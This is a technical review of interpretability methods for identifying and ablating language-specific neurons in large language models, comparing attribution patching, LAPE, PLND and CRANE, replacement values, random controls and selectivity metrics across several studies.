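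Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the method misses important components. One is saturation, where an attention weight very close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in a query or key. The gradient is then almost zero even if the full replacement would change the weight a lot. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

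The other problem is cancellation, which can affect feed-forward neurons too. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the estimate overstates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimated total is 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

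The approximation works better for small changes. Nanda found it good for the outputs of single attention heads and poor for a token's whole vector, which suggests it may work well for single neurons. But it can be inaccurate even for small parts of a model. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. The title's claim concerns finding circuits, and a rough ranking may be enough for that. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the method as a filter, then testing the highest-scoring components exactly. Those tests remove neurons that scored too high, but they can't recover neurons that scored too low to be tested.

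### Computing cost

All three methods take far less compute than silencing neurons one at a time. The table gives the approximate compute per text, or per pair of prompts, for the 352,000 feed-forward neurons of LLaMA-2 7B. The figures are based on Nanda's estimate that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and on the assumption that this also holds for CRANE.

| Method | Model runs | Cost in forward passes |
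|---|---|---|
| LAPE and other activation rules | one forward | 1 |
| PLND, feed-forward neurons only | one forward | about 1 |
| CRANE | one forward, one backward | about 3 |
| Attribution patching | two forward, one backward | about 4 |
| Silencing each neuron in turn | one forward per neuron | about 352,000 |

PLND takes more computation in the attention block, where it has to recompute the attention weights for every query and key column. Exact testing also takes much more computation if the goal is to find where in a text a neuron matters. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

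Among the less demanding methods, the amount of text probably affects the total computation more than the choice of method does. Attribution patching on one million tokens would take much less computation than LAPE on the 100 million that Tang and colleagues used for each language. Attribution patching needs more memory, however, because its backward pass requires storing the activations from the forward pass.

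### Neurons that matter only together

These methods score each neuron while leaving all the others unchanged, so they can miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough to push the output towards French, each scores zero even in an exact test, and neither is selected. If the model instead needs both, so that silencing one or both raises the NLL on French by 1 nat, the sum of their scores is twice their joint effect.

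Nanda points out that the direction of patching matters here. Copying a neuron's Spanish value into the French run tests whether its French value is necessary for the French answer, while copying its French value into the Spanish run tests whether that value is enough to change the answer. When either of two neurons is enough on its own, only the second test can detect them.

The linear estimate cannot represent such interactions, because its score for several neurons in one layer is the sum of their separate scores. Zhang and Wang show that a joint patch adds a term for every pair of components. LLaMA-2 7B has about 62 billion pairs of feed-forward neurons, too many to measure. PLND can also miss combined effects. If 500 neurons in a layer each have an importance of 0.02 and their vectors all point in the same direction, together they change the output by 10, but a threshold of 0.1 would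 exclude all of them.

Later parts of a model can also make up for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might therefore encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect after ablating single attention heads, although the repair was incomplete and varied a lot.

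In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a neuron-level explanation for the apparent repair that follows an ablation. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later units, 52 already opposed these core neurons in the intact model. As the researchers weakened the core signal, the opposition weakened in proportion. On this account, the apparent repair comes from the weakening of this existing opposition, and nothing new switches on after the ablation.

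In the models with two core neurons, altering both changed the later units more than altering either one alone, and for small changes the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. These results come from one task, scored at a single token, so they may not apply to writing in a language.

Compensation affects the methods differently. PLND measures a neuron's effect only within its own layer, so it can select a neuron whose contribution later layers largely cancel. Attribution patching follows the effect through those layers and would give the same neuron a low score. But if the compensation begins only after a large change, the gradient doesn't capture it. Attribution patching can then flag a neuron that seems unimportant in an exact test because a backup takes over. Nanda regards this as partly an advantage.

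To look for neurons that the estimates missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that did not score highly. This works well for finding single neurons with large effects, but it finds a redundant pair only if both members are in the same subset. A random half of the neurons contains a given pair about a quarter of the time, and a random 1% contains it about once in 10,000 draws. Larger subsets would help, but zero-ablating them soon damages everything the model does.

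## Silencing the neurons and scoring the damage

After identifying a set of neurons, researchers silence them and judge whether the damage is selective. Their conclusion depends on what value they substitute for each activation, where in the block they substitute it, which neurons they use for comparison and what formula they use to score the damage. Any of these choices can change which of two methods looks better.

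### The replacement value

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is the obvious choice because it deletes the neuron's term gⱼuⱼdⱼ from the block's output. But zero is somewhat arbitrary, and if a neuron is rarely near zero in ordinary text, zeroing it gives later layers an input unlike those in training. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), it is more principled to use the neuron's average activation over some reference text or its activation on a different input. Both delete only the information that varies across the reference text.

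The choice of reference text therefore matters a lot for language neurons. Suppose a neuron's gate activation averages 1.1 on French and 0 on other languages. Replacing the activation with its French average removes the variation from word to word, but the neuron still signals French on every token. Replacing it with the average over the other languages removes that signal. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses the average over the other languages, and "mean-patching" here refers to that method.

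The paper also silenced the same neurons with zeros. The table gives the on-target rise in NLL, in nats, for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text.

| Language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, mean | Overlap, zero | Overlap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
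| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.406 | 0.568 | 0.373 | 1.198 |

Silencing the overlap method's neurons does about twice as much damage as silencing LAPE's with mean-patching, but slightly less with zeros, so the overlap method's large advantage depends on the replacement value. Because it selects about a third fewer neurons, it still does more damage per neuron with zeros in five of the seven languages.

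Most of the overlap method's English neurons are nearly inactive on English text and active on other languages, so setting them to zero does only 0.011 nats of damage. Mean-patching sets them to about 0.69 on average, which switches them on and does 1.466 nats of damage. This larger damage shows that the model predicts English badly when these neurons are active, not that English depends on what they contribute.

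The paper describes the two interventions as giving relatively similar results outside English, which is hard to reconcile with an elevenfold difference for Spanish. The Spanish neurons average 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on other languages, so zeroing and mean-patching set a typical one to almost the same value. About 2% of them, roughly a dozen, have a negative average on Spanish. If some of those are strongly active in other languages, mean-patching would switch them on, and a few neurons could be causing most of the damage. Patching them separately would show whether they are.

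Reversing a neuron's activation can do more damage than setting it to zero. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), reversing the sign of the negative activations in a selected 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, a loss increase of 5.9 nats. Setting the same neurons' positive activations to zero did less damage, even though the positive activations carry most of the information.

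#### Low percentiles

Mondal and colleagues argue that zero isn't a true "off" value, because setting neurons to zero did little harm to task performance, whereas setting them to a low percentile of their activations, such as the 10th, clearly lowered it. Their measurements on Llama 3.1 may explain the difference. The average activation is about −0.26, the 10th percentile is about −0.68, and the 75th percentile is still slightly below zero, so a neuron set to zero is more active than it is on most tokens.

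The −0.68 figure is probably a value from before the activation function, since Swish never returns anything below about −0.28. Swish turns −0.68 into −0.23, which still contributes to the output, with the opposite sign from a positive gate. Setting a neuron to a low percentile of its values therefore doesn't remove its effect. Turning a neuron "off" can mean making it contribute nothing, which only a value of zero guarantees, or giving it the value it usually takes when it isn't responding.

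Mondal and colleagues also took their percentiles from the target language, so the replacement is a low value for that language and not necessarily a typical value for another. Their results with LAPE's neurons don't consistently support the argument either. On a question-answering test, setting the neurons to the 10th percentile did more harm than setting them to zero in Vietnamese, but much less in Hindi.

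Outside language neurons, the replacement value often matters less. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zeros with averages for units tied to grammatical rules. In five of seven models, the accuracy losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.988 or higher. Those models had average activations within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two replacements were practically the same. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied neurons important for particular tasks, such as addition. Neurons chosen by one of its two selection methods were equally necessary under both replacements, and the gap between damage to their own task and damage to other tasks was 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 with averages. Choosing a replacement value is harder for language neurons because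 researchers select them for having different averages in different languages.

### The gate or the product

Patching the gate activation differs from patching the product gⱼuⱼ only when the replacement isn't zero. With the gate fixed at 0.69, the product still varies from token to token because uⱼ does, whereas fixing the product at its average makes the neuron add the same vector to every token.

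A neuron's gate might be near zero on English and always 0.69 on other languages, while its uⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Patching the gate on English text makes the product either +0.69 or −0.69, as it is in the other languages. But the product averages zero over those languages because the positive and negative values cancel, so patching the product would keep the neuron silent.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested both sites on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives selectivity on Wikipedia text for LAPE, Zhang and colleagues' modified LAPE, and the overlap method.

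| Selected using | Patched at | LAPE | Modified LAPE | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate | gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| product | gate | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| product | product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |

Moving both selection and patching to the product cut LAPE's selectivity from 22.8 to 3.9 and the overlap method's from 273.7 to 97.2. Nearly all of LAPE's loss came from selection, because the product is positive about half the time in every language. For the overlap method, moving the patch did more harm than moving the selection. The paper attributes this to the smaller differences between languages at the product, which mean that mean-patching changes less there. A typical neuron's averages have a spread of 0.018 at the product, compared with 0.077 at the gate. In SmolLM3-3B, the overlap method's selectivity fell proportionally further, from 187.3 to 57.4.

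The product is arguably the more relevant site, since the block multiplies it by dⱼ and adds the result to the output. Patching the gate is still a legitimate experiment, but it tests what happens when the gate opens as it would for another language. Armstrong and colleagues avoid the issue when silencing neurons by setting the product to zero. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported a zero-ablation result alongside any mean-patching result, because zero-ablation doesn't depend on the site.

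### Random controls

Silencing any few thousand neurons may do some harm, so the damage from a selected set means little without a comparison. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replacing the activations of the 1% of units most associated with a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, nearly three-quarters as much, so without this control it would have been easy to overstate the effect specific to the selected units.

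#### Matching the count

The simplest control is to silence an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Le and Li draw these from the same kinds of matrix as the selected neurons. Armstrong and colleagues draw one random set for each set size and reuse it for all the languages they test.

Relying on a single random set of neurons as the control is risky when the test is small. On 150 maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 36.0% with the random set silenced, presumably by chance. With the Spanish set silenced, it was 32.0%, slightly better than the intact model but 4 points worse than the control. Armstrong and colleagues report this as a 4-point loss and describe their figures for this model as conservative, but the unusually high control score makes every loss look larger. Using several random sets would give a steadier baseline and some idea of its spread.

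#### Matching the layers

Language neurons aren't spread evenly through a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 66% of the overlap method's single-language neurons are in the last five of 32 layers, as are 49% of LAPE's. A random draw from the whole model would put about 16% there. If silencing neurons in late layers does more or less harm than silencing them elsewhere, comparing language neurons with an equal number of randomly drawn ones can't separate the effect of layer from the effect of language.

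*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* avoids this by drawing the same number of random neurons from each layer as it selected from that layer. Armstrong and colleagues draw their random neurons from the whole model, although their Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers.

#### Matching the displacement

Mean-patching raises a further problem because it moves each neuron by the difference in its average activation between languages, and the overlap method selects the neurons for which that difference is largest. Such large shifts might do damage whichever neurons they affect. To check this, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* drew random neurons from outside the selected sets, matched by count in each layer, and moved each one as many standard deviations from its own target-language average as its counterpart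 in the selected set. The shifts ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the language.

The control raised on-target NLL by 0.013 nats, averaged over seven languages and three random draws, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. It raised NLL on the other languages by the same 0.013 nats, whereas the selected neurons raised it by only 0.006. Halving the movement reduced the control's on-target damage to 0.006. The selected neurons did 242 times as much damage as the control for Vietnamese, the largest ratio, and 15 times as much for Chinese, the smallest, where neither set did much damage.

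This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters, although the matching is only approximate. Standard deviations differ between neurons, so two neurons can move by the same number of standard deviations and change the output by very different amounts. The French neurons average 1.13 on French and −0.03 on other languages. That gap is 2.12 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.55. If the percentiles that Mondal and colleagues measured are from before the activation function, about 95% of gate activations in a typical neuron lie between −0.28 and 0.18. A random neuron therefore probably has a much smaller standard deviation and moves perhaps a quarter or a fifth as far in absolute terms.

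A stricter control would match the size of the change in the block's output. It would probably not close the gap, since halving the movement only halved the damage. If damage stays roughly proportional to movement, moving the random neurons five times as far would cause about 0.07 nats of damage, far below 1.198.

#### Matching the damage

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which compares damaged models with recordings of brain activity, proposes a different control. The overall loss of language ability is held constant while the choice of removed parameters varies, and the experiment is repeated at several lesion sizes. For French neurons, this would mean silencing random neurons until French NLL had risen as much as it did with the French set, then comparing how much silencing each set damages Chinese and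 Vietnamese.

This would be a fairer test of selectivity than matching the number of neurons, because a small random set may do too little damage to compare. Armstrong and colleagues varied the size, silencing between 0.5% and 20% of neurons, but compared each set with a random set of equal size. Le and Li also matched only the size.

### Ratios and net damage

The most common score is selectivity, the ratio of average on-target damage to average off-target damage. When a set of neurons is assigned to two or more languages, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* divides the average damage to those languages by the average damage to the remaining languages.

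A good set of neurons should cause almost no off-target damage, but the selectivity ratio becomes unstable when that damage is close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that both LAPE and the overlap method select cause 0.265 nats of on-target damage and have a selectivity of 203. The neurons that only the overlap method selects cause slightly more, 0.295 nats, but have a selectivity of 75. The gap in selectivity comes almost entirely from off-target damage, which is about 0.0013 nats for the first set and 0.0039 for the second. These amounts raise perplexity by 0.13% and 0.39%, a difference few people would care about.

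Selectivity also depends on how researchers average across languages. Suppose silencing the French set does 1 nat of damage on target and 0.1 off target, and silencing the Chinese set does 1 and 0.001. The ratios are 10 and 1,000, which average 505, but dividing the average on-target damage by the average off-target damage gives about 20. A single language with very little off-target damage can greatly raise an average of ratios. The same overlap neurons have a selectivity of 273.7 in one of the paper's comparisons and 198 in another, both on Wikipedia text, probably because the two comparisons average differently. On FLORES, a collection of translated sentences, the figures are 641.2 and 408.

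Armstrong and colleagues subtract the damage from a random set before computing their ratio:

net damage = NLL with the selected set silenced − NLL with the random set silenced

This takes out general damage, but it allows the bottom of the ratio to be negative.

| Model | Average on-target net damage | Average off-target net damage | Size of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 | 152 |
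| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | +0.006 | 562 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the rounded averages, and the paper gives its highest ratio as 595. The paper's range of 37 to over 500 ignores the minus signs. A negative value means that silencing a language's neurons harmed the other languages less than silencing random neurons did. This is plausible, because every language uses many of the randomly chosen neurons. With the signs ignored, Llama-3.2-3B has the lowest ratio even though silencing its language-specific neurons harmed the other languages least, relative to the control. If Mistral's off-target damage had been 0.016 instead of 0.006, its ratio would have been about 211. The net damages are more informative than the ratio, and they support the paper's main claim well enough on their own.

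A high ratio also doesn't mean the damage was large. The overlap method's 27 Chinese neurons could have a fairly high ratio even though silencing them raises the loss on Chinese by only 0.009 nats. An average over the other languages can also hide serious damage to one of them.

### LangSpec-F1 and CRANE's results

Le and Li designed a score, LangSpec-F1, that takes account of both problems. It rewards a large loss in the target language and uses the worst-affected other language instead of an average. If D is the drop in accuracy on the target language, M the largest drop on any other language, and S the intact model's accuracy on the target language, then

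precision = D / (D + M)

recall = D / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rise in accuracy counts as a drop of zero. The table shows their results on LLaMA-2 7B, where they silenced neurons by setting them to zero. The tests are exam questions for English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval) and a reading test for Vietnamese (Belebele), all multiple-choice with four options.

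| Silenced set | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
| LAPE, English | 0.458 | 0.335 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.000 |
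| Random, English-sized | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese-sized | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese-sized | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.060 |

CRANE, which selects neurons by their relevance to the output, does best on Vietnamese. Silencing the neurons it selects for Vietnamese cuts accuracy by 0.149 in Vietnamese, 0.106 in English and 0.065 in Chinese. Precision is 0.149 / (0.149 + 0.106) = 0.58, recall is 0.149 / 0.372 = 0.40, and the score is 0.47.

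A score of 0.47 is less impressive after accounting for guessing. Random guessing scores 0.25 on these tests, so the intact model's Vietnamese score is only 0.122 above guessing, and silencing CRANE's Vietnamese set lowers that score to 0.223, below guessing. Silencing this set removes all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, but also about two-thirds of it in Chinese and half in English. CRANE's English set does worse on this measure. Silencing it removes about 53% of the advantage in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese, so it damages English the least. The Chinese percentages are rough because the intact model scored less than 0.10 above guessing in Chinese.

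LangSpec-F1 doesn't account for any of this, because it uses raw accuracy. If removing a set of neurons reduced the model to guessing on all three tests, accuracy would fall by 0.208 in English and by 0.122 in Vietnamese, the next largest drop. The set would score 0.53 as an English set, because English has the most accuracy to lose. That is higher than any of CRANE's scores in the table, even though the damage is completely general.

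CRANE's Chinese set scores 0.078, worse than the 0.153 for a random set of the same size. The random set cut Chinese accuracy by about twice as much, and CRANE's set did more harm to Vietnamese than to Chinese. Le and Li write that CRANE consistently outscores both LAPE and random sets in every language and benchmark setting, but their table contradicts this. The random set's result also shows how much of a score can be noise, since those neurons had no connection to Chinese.

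The tests make the languages hard to compare. The English and Chinese questions mostly test knowledge, while the Vietnamese ones ask about a passage given to the model. A neuron that helps the model use a long passage in any language would look like a Vietnamese neuron. This may well have happened, since all three CRANE sets reduced Vietnamese accuracy by at least 0.038, and the Chinese set reduced it more than any other score. Belebele exists in 122 language variants, including English and Chinese, so Le and Li could have used the same reading test for all three languages.

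They also asked open-ended questions in each language and had GPT-4o mark the answers from 1 to 10. This changed the ranking of the neuron sets. The Chinese set, CRANE's worst on the multiple-choice tests, scored 0.46, against 0.14 for random neurons. The Vietnamese set fell from 0.47 on the multiple-choice tests to 0.13, and damaged English and Chinese answers more than Vietnamese ones. The base model's Vietnamese answers averaged only 1.93, so they had little room to get worse. For English, CRANE scored 0.53 and the random set 0.44, a small difference given how noisy such marks are.

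Le and Li then silenced the same neurons in LLaMA-2 7B-Chat, a version of the model trained to hold conversations. It answers open-ended questions much better, so its marks have more room to fall. Silencing the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese marks from 7.0 to 4.9 and Chinese marks from 6.8 to 5.5, and left English almost unchanged. This is the best evidence that CRANE finds something selective. But silencing the English set lowered Vietnamese marks from 7.0 to 3.2 and English marks only from 8.0 to 5.9. Le and Li didn't test random sets in this part of the study, so it isn't clear how much of either result is general damage.

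### Does the model need LAPE's neurons?

Le and Li conclude from LAPE's near-zero scores that neurons can be active mainly in one language without being necessary for it. Armstrong and colleagues repeat this conclusion in arguing for their own approach. The general point is right, but the results don't show that LAPE's neurons in particular are unnecessary.

Random neurons are a poor benchmark for necessity because they include some that every task needs. LAPE's Chinese set may still matter for Chinese even though silencing a random set does more harm. Testing selectivity requires comparing the damage across languages, and multiple-choice accuracy is too coarse for that when every change is about a point, as with LAPE here.

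Prediction is a more sensitive test, and zeroing LAPE's neurons harms it considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raises Vietnamese NLL by 0.406 nats, which increases perplexity by half, and Japanese NLL by 1.724 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 5.6. Le and Li also used zero as the replacement value, so that choice can't explain the whole disagreement.

Patching the neurons that LAPE identifies can also lower accuracy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* mean-patched them in Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on Belebele in seven languages. Accuracy in the targeted language fell by 2.75 percentage points on average, and accuracy in other languages by 0.07. Of 6,300 answers, 392 went from right to wrong and 219 from wrong to right, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Vietnamese accuracy fell by 4.56 points, whereas Le and Li saw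 a slight rise on the same test. On MGSM, a set of maths problems for which the model had to write out its reasoning in the language of the question, accuracy in the targeted language fell by 6.96 points on average, and by 23.6 in Japanese.

The two studies used different models, and the newer one starts with higher accuracy, so its accuracy can fall further. Mean-patching LAPE's Vietnamese neurons also does about twice as much damage as zeroing them, at least in NLL. Either difference could explain the conflicting Vietnamese results, and zeroing the neurons in both models on the same questions would help separate their effects.

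LAPE fails for English. Silencing its 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raises NLL on English text by only 0.004 nats under either replacement and lowers the English Belebele score by 0.33 points, so there is no sign that the model needs them. For Japanese and Vietnamese, the evidence suggests that the model does need the neurons LAPE finds. Le and Li's result is best read as a finding about multiple-choice questions in LLaMA-2 7B. They didn't measure NLL for CRANE's neuron sets, so we don't yet know whether CRANE is better than LAPE at finding the neurons a model needs to predict text in a language.

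## What a language loses when its neurons are silenced

Four studies have silenced neurons chosen for one language and then checked the effect on others. Two date from 2024, one from August 2026 and one from September 2026. All four found that silencing a small share of a model's neurons can greatly reduce its performance in one language. They disagree about how much performance drops in the other languages, partly because they measured different things.

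### Graded answers in LLaMA-2 70B

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The first row below gives the intact model's grades, and each other row gives the change after Tang and colleagues set one group of neurons to zero. Each of the six language sets contains between 4,980 and 6,154 neurons, at most 0.27% of the model's total.

| Silenced set | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
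|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
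| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Each language's grade falls most when its own neurons are silenced, but the other languages' grades fall too. Silencing the Spanish neurons lowers French from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as low as silencing the French neurons does (2.50). Silencing the random set moved grades by up to 0.26 in either direction, so this difference is well within the noise. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons lowers French by 1.00 and Spanish by 1.02, slightly more than it lowers Vietnamese (0.96).

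On average across the table, silencing a language's set of neurons lowers that language's grade by 1.39 points and each other language's by 0.63, a ratio of 2.2. Armstrong and colleagues call their matrices for school subjects flat, with ratios of up to 2.4. The scales differ too much for a strict comparison, but these grades alone are not convincing evidence that each set of neurons belongs to a single language.

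Some of the spillover comes from neurons that are on more than one language's list. The model has about 23,000 selected neurons, but the seven lists, including English, have 34,527 entries in total, so each selected neuron is on about 1.5 lists on average.

The results are much clearer when measured by perplexity. When Tang and colleagues silenced the neurons LAPE had identified for one language in the smaller LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose mostly in that language, and they describe the effect on other languages as negligible. They found similar patterns in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. They tested on Wikipedia text from after September 2022 so that LLaMA-2 and BLOOM wouldn't have seen it in training.

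The two measures may differ because a perplexity test always gives the model the correct preceding words, while a model writing an answer has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. A slight weakness in French could therefore grow over a few hundred tokens. This is a guess, since the perplexity results come from several models and the grades from only one.

Tang and colleagues also raised the share of neurons they selected from 0 to 10%, silencing the French ones each time. French perplexity rose significantly and most other languages changed relatively little, but Spanish was again an exception. Selecting more neurons evidently doesn't separate the effect on French from the effect on Spanish, its closest relative in the test. They tested the full range for French only, and report that other languages gave similar results.

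### Summaries after silencing 0.13% of the units

Zhao and colleagues tested PLND, which selects neurons by how much they change their own layer's output, on two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. The models summarised news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Zhao and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both a summary and a reference summary.

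Silencing about 0.13% of the units took Vicuna's average score from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units left the scores at 26.7 and 25.7. Zhao and colleagues report that the models no longer produced meaningful content. ROUGE-L alone can't establish this, because a good English summary of a Chinese article would also score close to zero.

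The random control is also weak. PLND selects units that add a lot to their layer's output, and silencing such units could badly impair a model in any language. A better check would be to silence the French set and ask for an English summary, but this experiment didn't include English.

Other experiments in the paper did, though they silenced only some layers at a time. The table gives Vicuna's results, averaged over the targeted languages. For each language, the researchers silenced its units, then tested the model in that language and in English.

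| Units silenced | Test | English | Targeted languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 layers | questions about a passage | 57.5 → 56.5 | 53.9 → 46.0 |
| Middle layers | questions about a passage | 57.5 → 40.9 | 53.9 → 38.6 |
| Middle layers, attention only | common-sense questions | 57.8 → 33.7 | 39.5 → 30.3 |
| Middle layers, feed-forward only | common-sense questions | 57.8 → 57.5 | 39.5 → 37.5 |
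| Last 2 layers | summaries | 13.1 → 13.1 | 26.6 → 25.7 |

Silencing other languages' units in the early or late layers barely affects English scores. In the middle layers, silencing only feed-forward units also has little effect on English, but when attention units are included, English scores fall at least as much as those of the targeted languages. In the worst case, silencing the "Spanish" attention units of the middle layers lowered English from 57.8 to 20.4 and Spanish from 44.3 to 25.0, so English lost about twice as many points.

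Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reasons in English in its middle layers, whatever language the question is in. It could also result from PLND's selection rule, which can put a generally important unit on every language's list. Either way, these attention units are not specific to Spanish.

Silencing feed-forward neurons does much less damage to English. Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral on maths problems after silencing everything PLND had selected except the attention units of the middle layers. Its English score went from 46.0 to 46.2, while the average of the other languages fell from 26.3 to 18.3. So the units whose silencing damages English seem to be mainly in the attention blocks, which the other three studies don't touch.

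The early-layer contrast between Chinese and English partly reflects how Zhao and colleagues chose the number of layers to count as early. They tested Chinese reading questions and picked the number that lowered Chinese scores most and English scores least. In Vicuna, silencing the Chinese neurons in the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by only 0.4 points, whereas silencing those in the first eight lowered it by 10.6. German and Spanish played no part in the choice, so they give a fairer picture. Silencing the German neurons lowered the German score by 9.6 points and the English score by 1.8, but silencing the Spanish neurons lowered the Spanish score by only 3.3 and the English score by 1.4.

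Zhao and colleagues have shown that 0.13% of a model's units can be essential for summarising in French or Chinese, but they have not shown that silencing those units leaves other languages intact. Their main result comes from silencing the selected units in all layers at once, including the attention units that English needs, so English summaries would probably have collapsed as well.

### Zeroing 2% of the neurons in three instruction-tuned models

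Armstrong and colleagues reported the largest losses in August 2026. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, setting 2% of the neurons to zero for each of English, Spanish, Chinese and code. On-target net damage averaged 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats respectively, which corresponds to multiplying perplexity by about 6, 9 and 29. Off-target damage averaged close to zero.

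The largest increase in negative log-likelihood (NLL) was for Chinese in Mistral 7B, where silencing 9,175 neurons raised it by 8.58 nats and multiplied perplexity by about 5,300. Silencing the same neurons raised English perplexity by 1.3%. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give an NLL of 10.4 nats. If the intact model's NLL on Chinese was around 2 nats, the model with silenced neurons predicted Chinese about as well as uniform guessing would.

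Mistral's average also depends heavily on the Chinese result. The other three sets average only 1.63 nats. Because the averages rise with model size, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that language-specific neurons matter more for their language in larger models. But the three models come from three developers and differ in training data and tokenizers, and the increase from 2.19 to 3.37 could be entirely due to Chinese.

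They also describe the effects that Tang and colleagues found as much smaller than their own. The results aren't directly comparable, because they silenced about ten times as large a share of the model for each language as Tang's team did. When another team zeroed the Japanese neurons that LAPE identified in Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.19% of that model, the negative log-likelihood on Japanese rose by 1.72 nats.

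#### How the damage grows with the number of neurons

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, silencing between 0.5% and 20% of the neurons. They report that for Chinese in Mistral 7B, silencing 2% did 91.6% as much damage as silencing 20%. The last row of the table is derived from that figure.

| Share silenced | Neurons | Rise in NLL (nats) | Rise per 1,000 neurons added |
|---|---|---|---|
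| 0.5% | 2,293 | 6.09 | 2.66 |
| 2% | 9,175 | 8.58 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 22,937 | 9.03 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 91,750 | about 9.37 | 0.005 |

The start of the curve gives some support to the idea that Chinese depends almost entirely on the first few thousand neurons, since silencing 0.5% of the neurons multiplies perplexity by more than 400. But the flat part provides little evidence about the neurons added later. By then the model is already close to guessing and can't get much worse. The harm from silencing a random set of neurons, which is subtracted from each result, also increases as the set grows. Silencing the later neurons while leaving the first 2,293 intact would show whether the later ones matter.

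The other curves are less steep. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, silencing 0.5% of the neurons for Chinese does 0.57 nats of damage, less than a tenth of the figure for Mistral. English has the shallowest curve in all three models.

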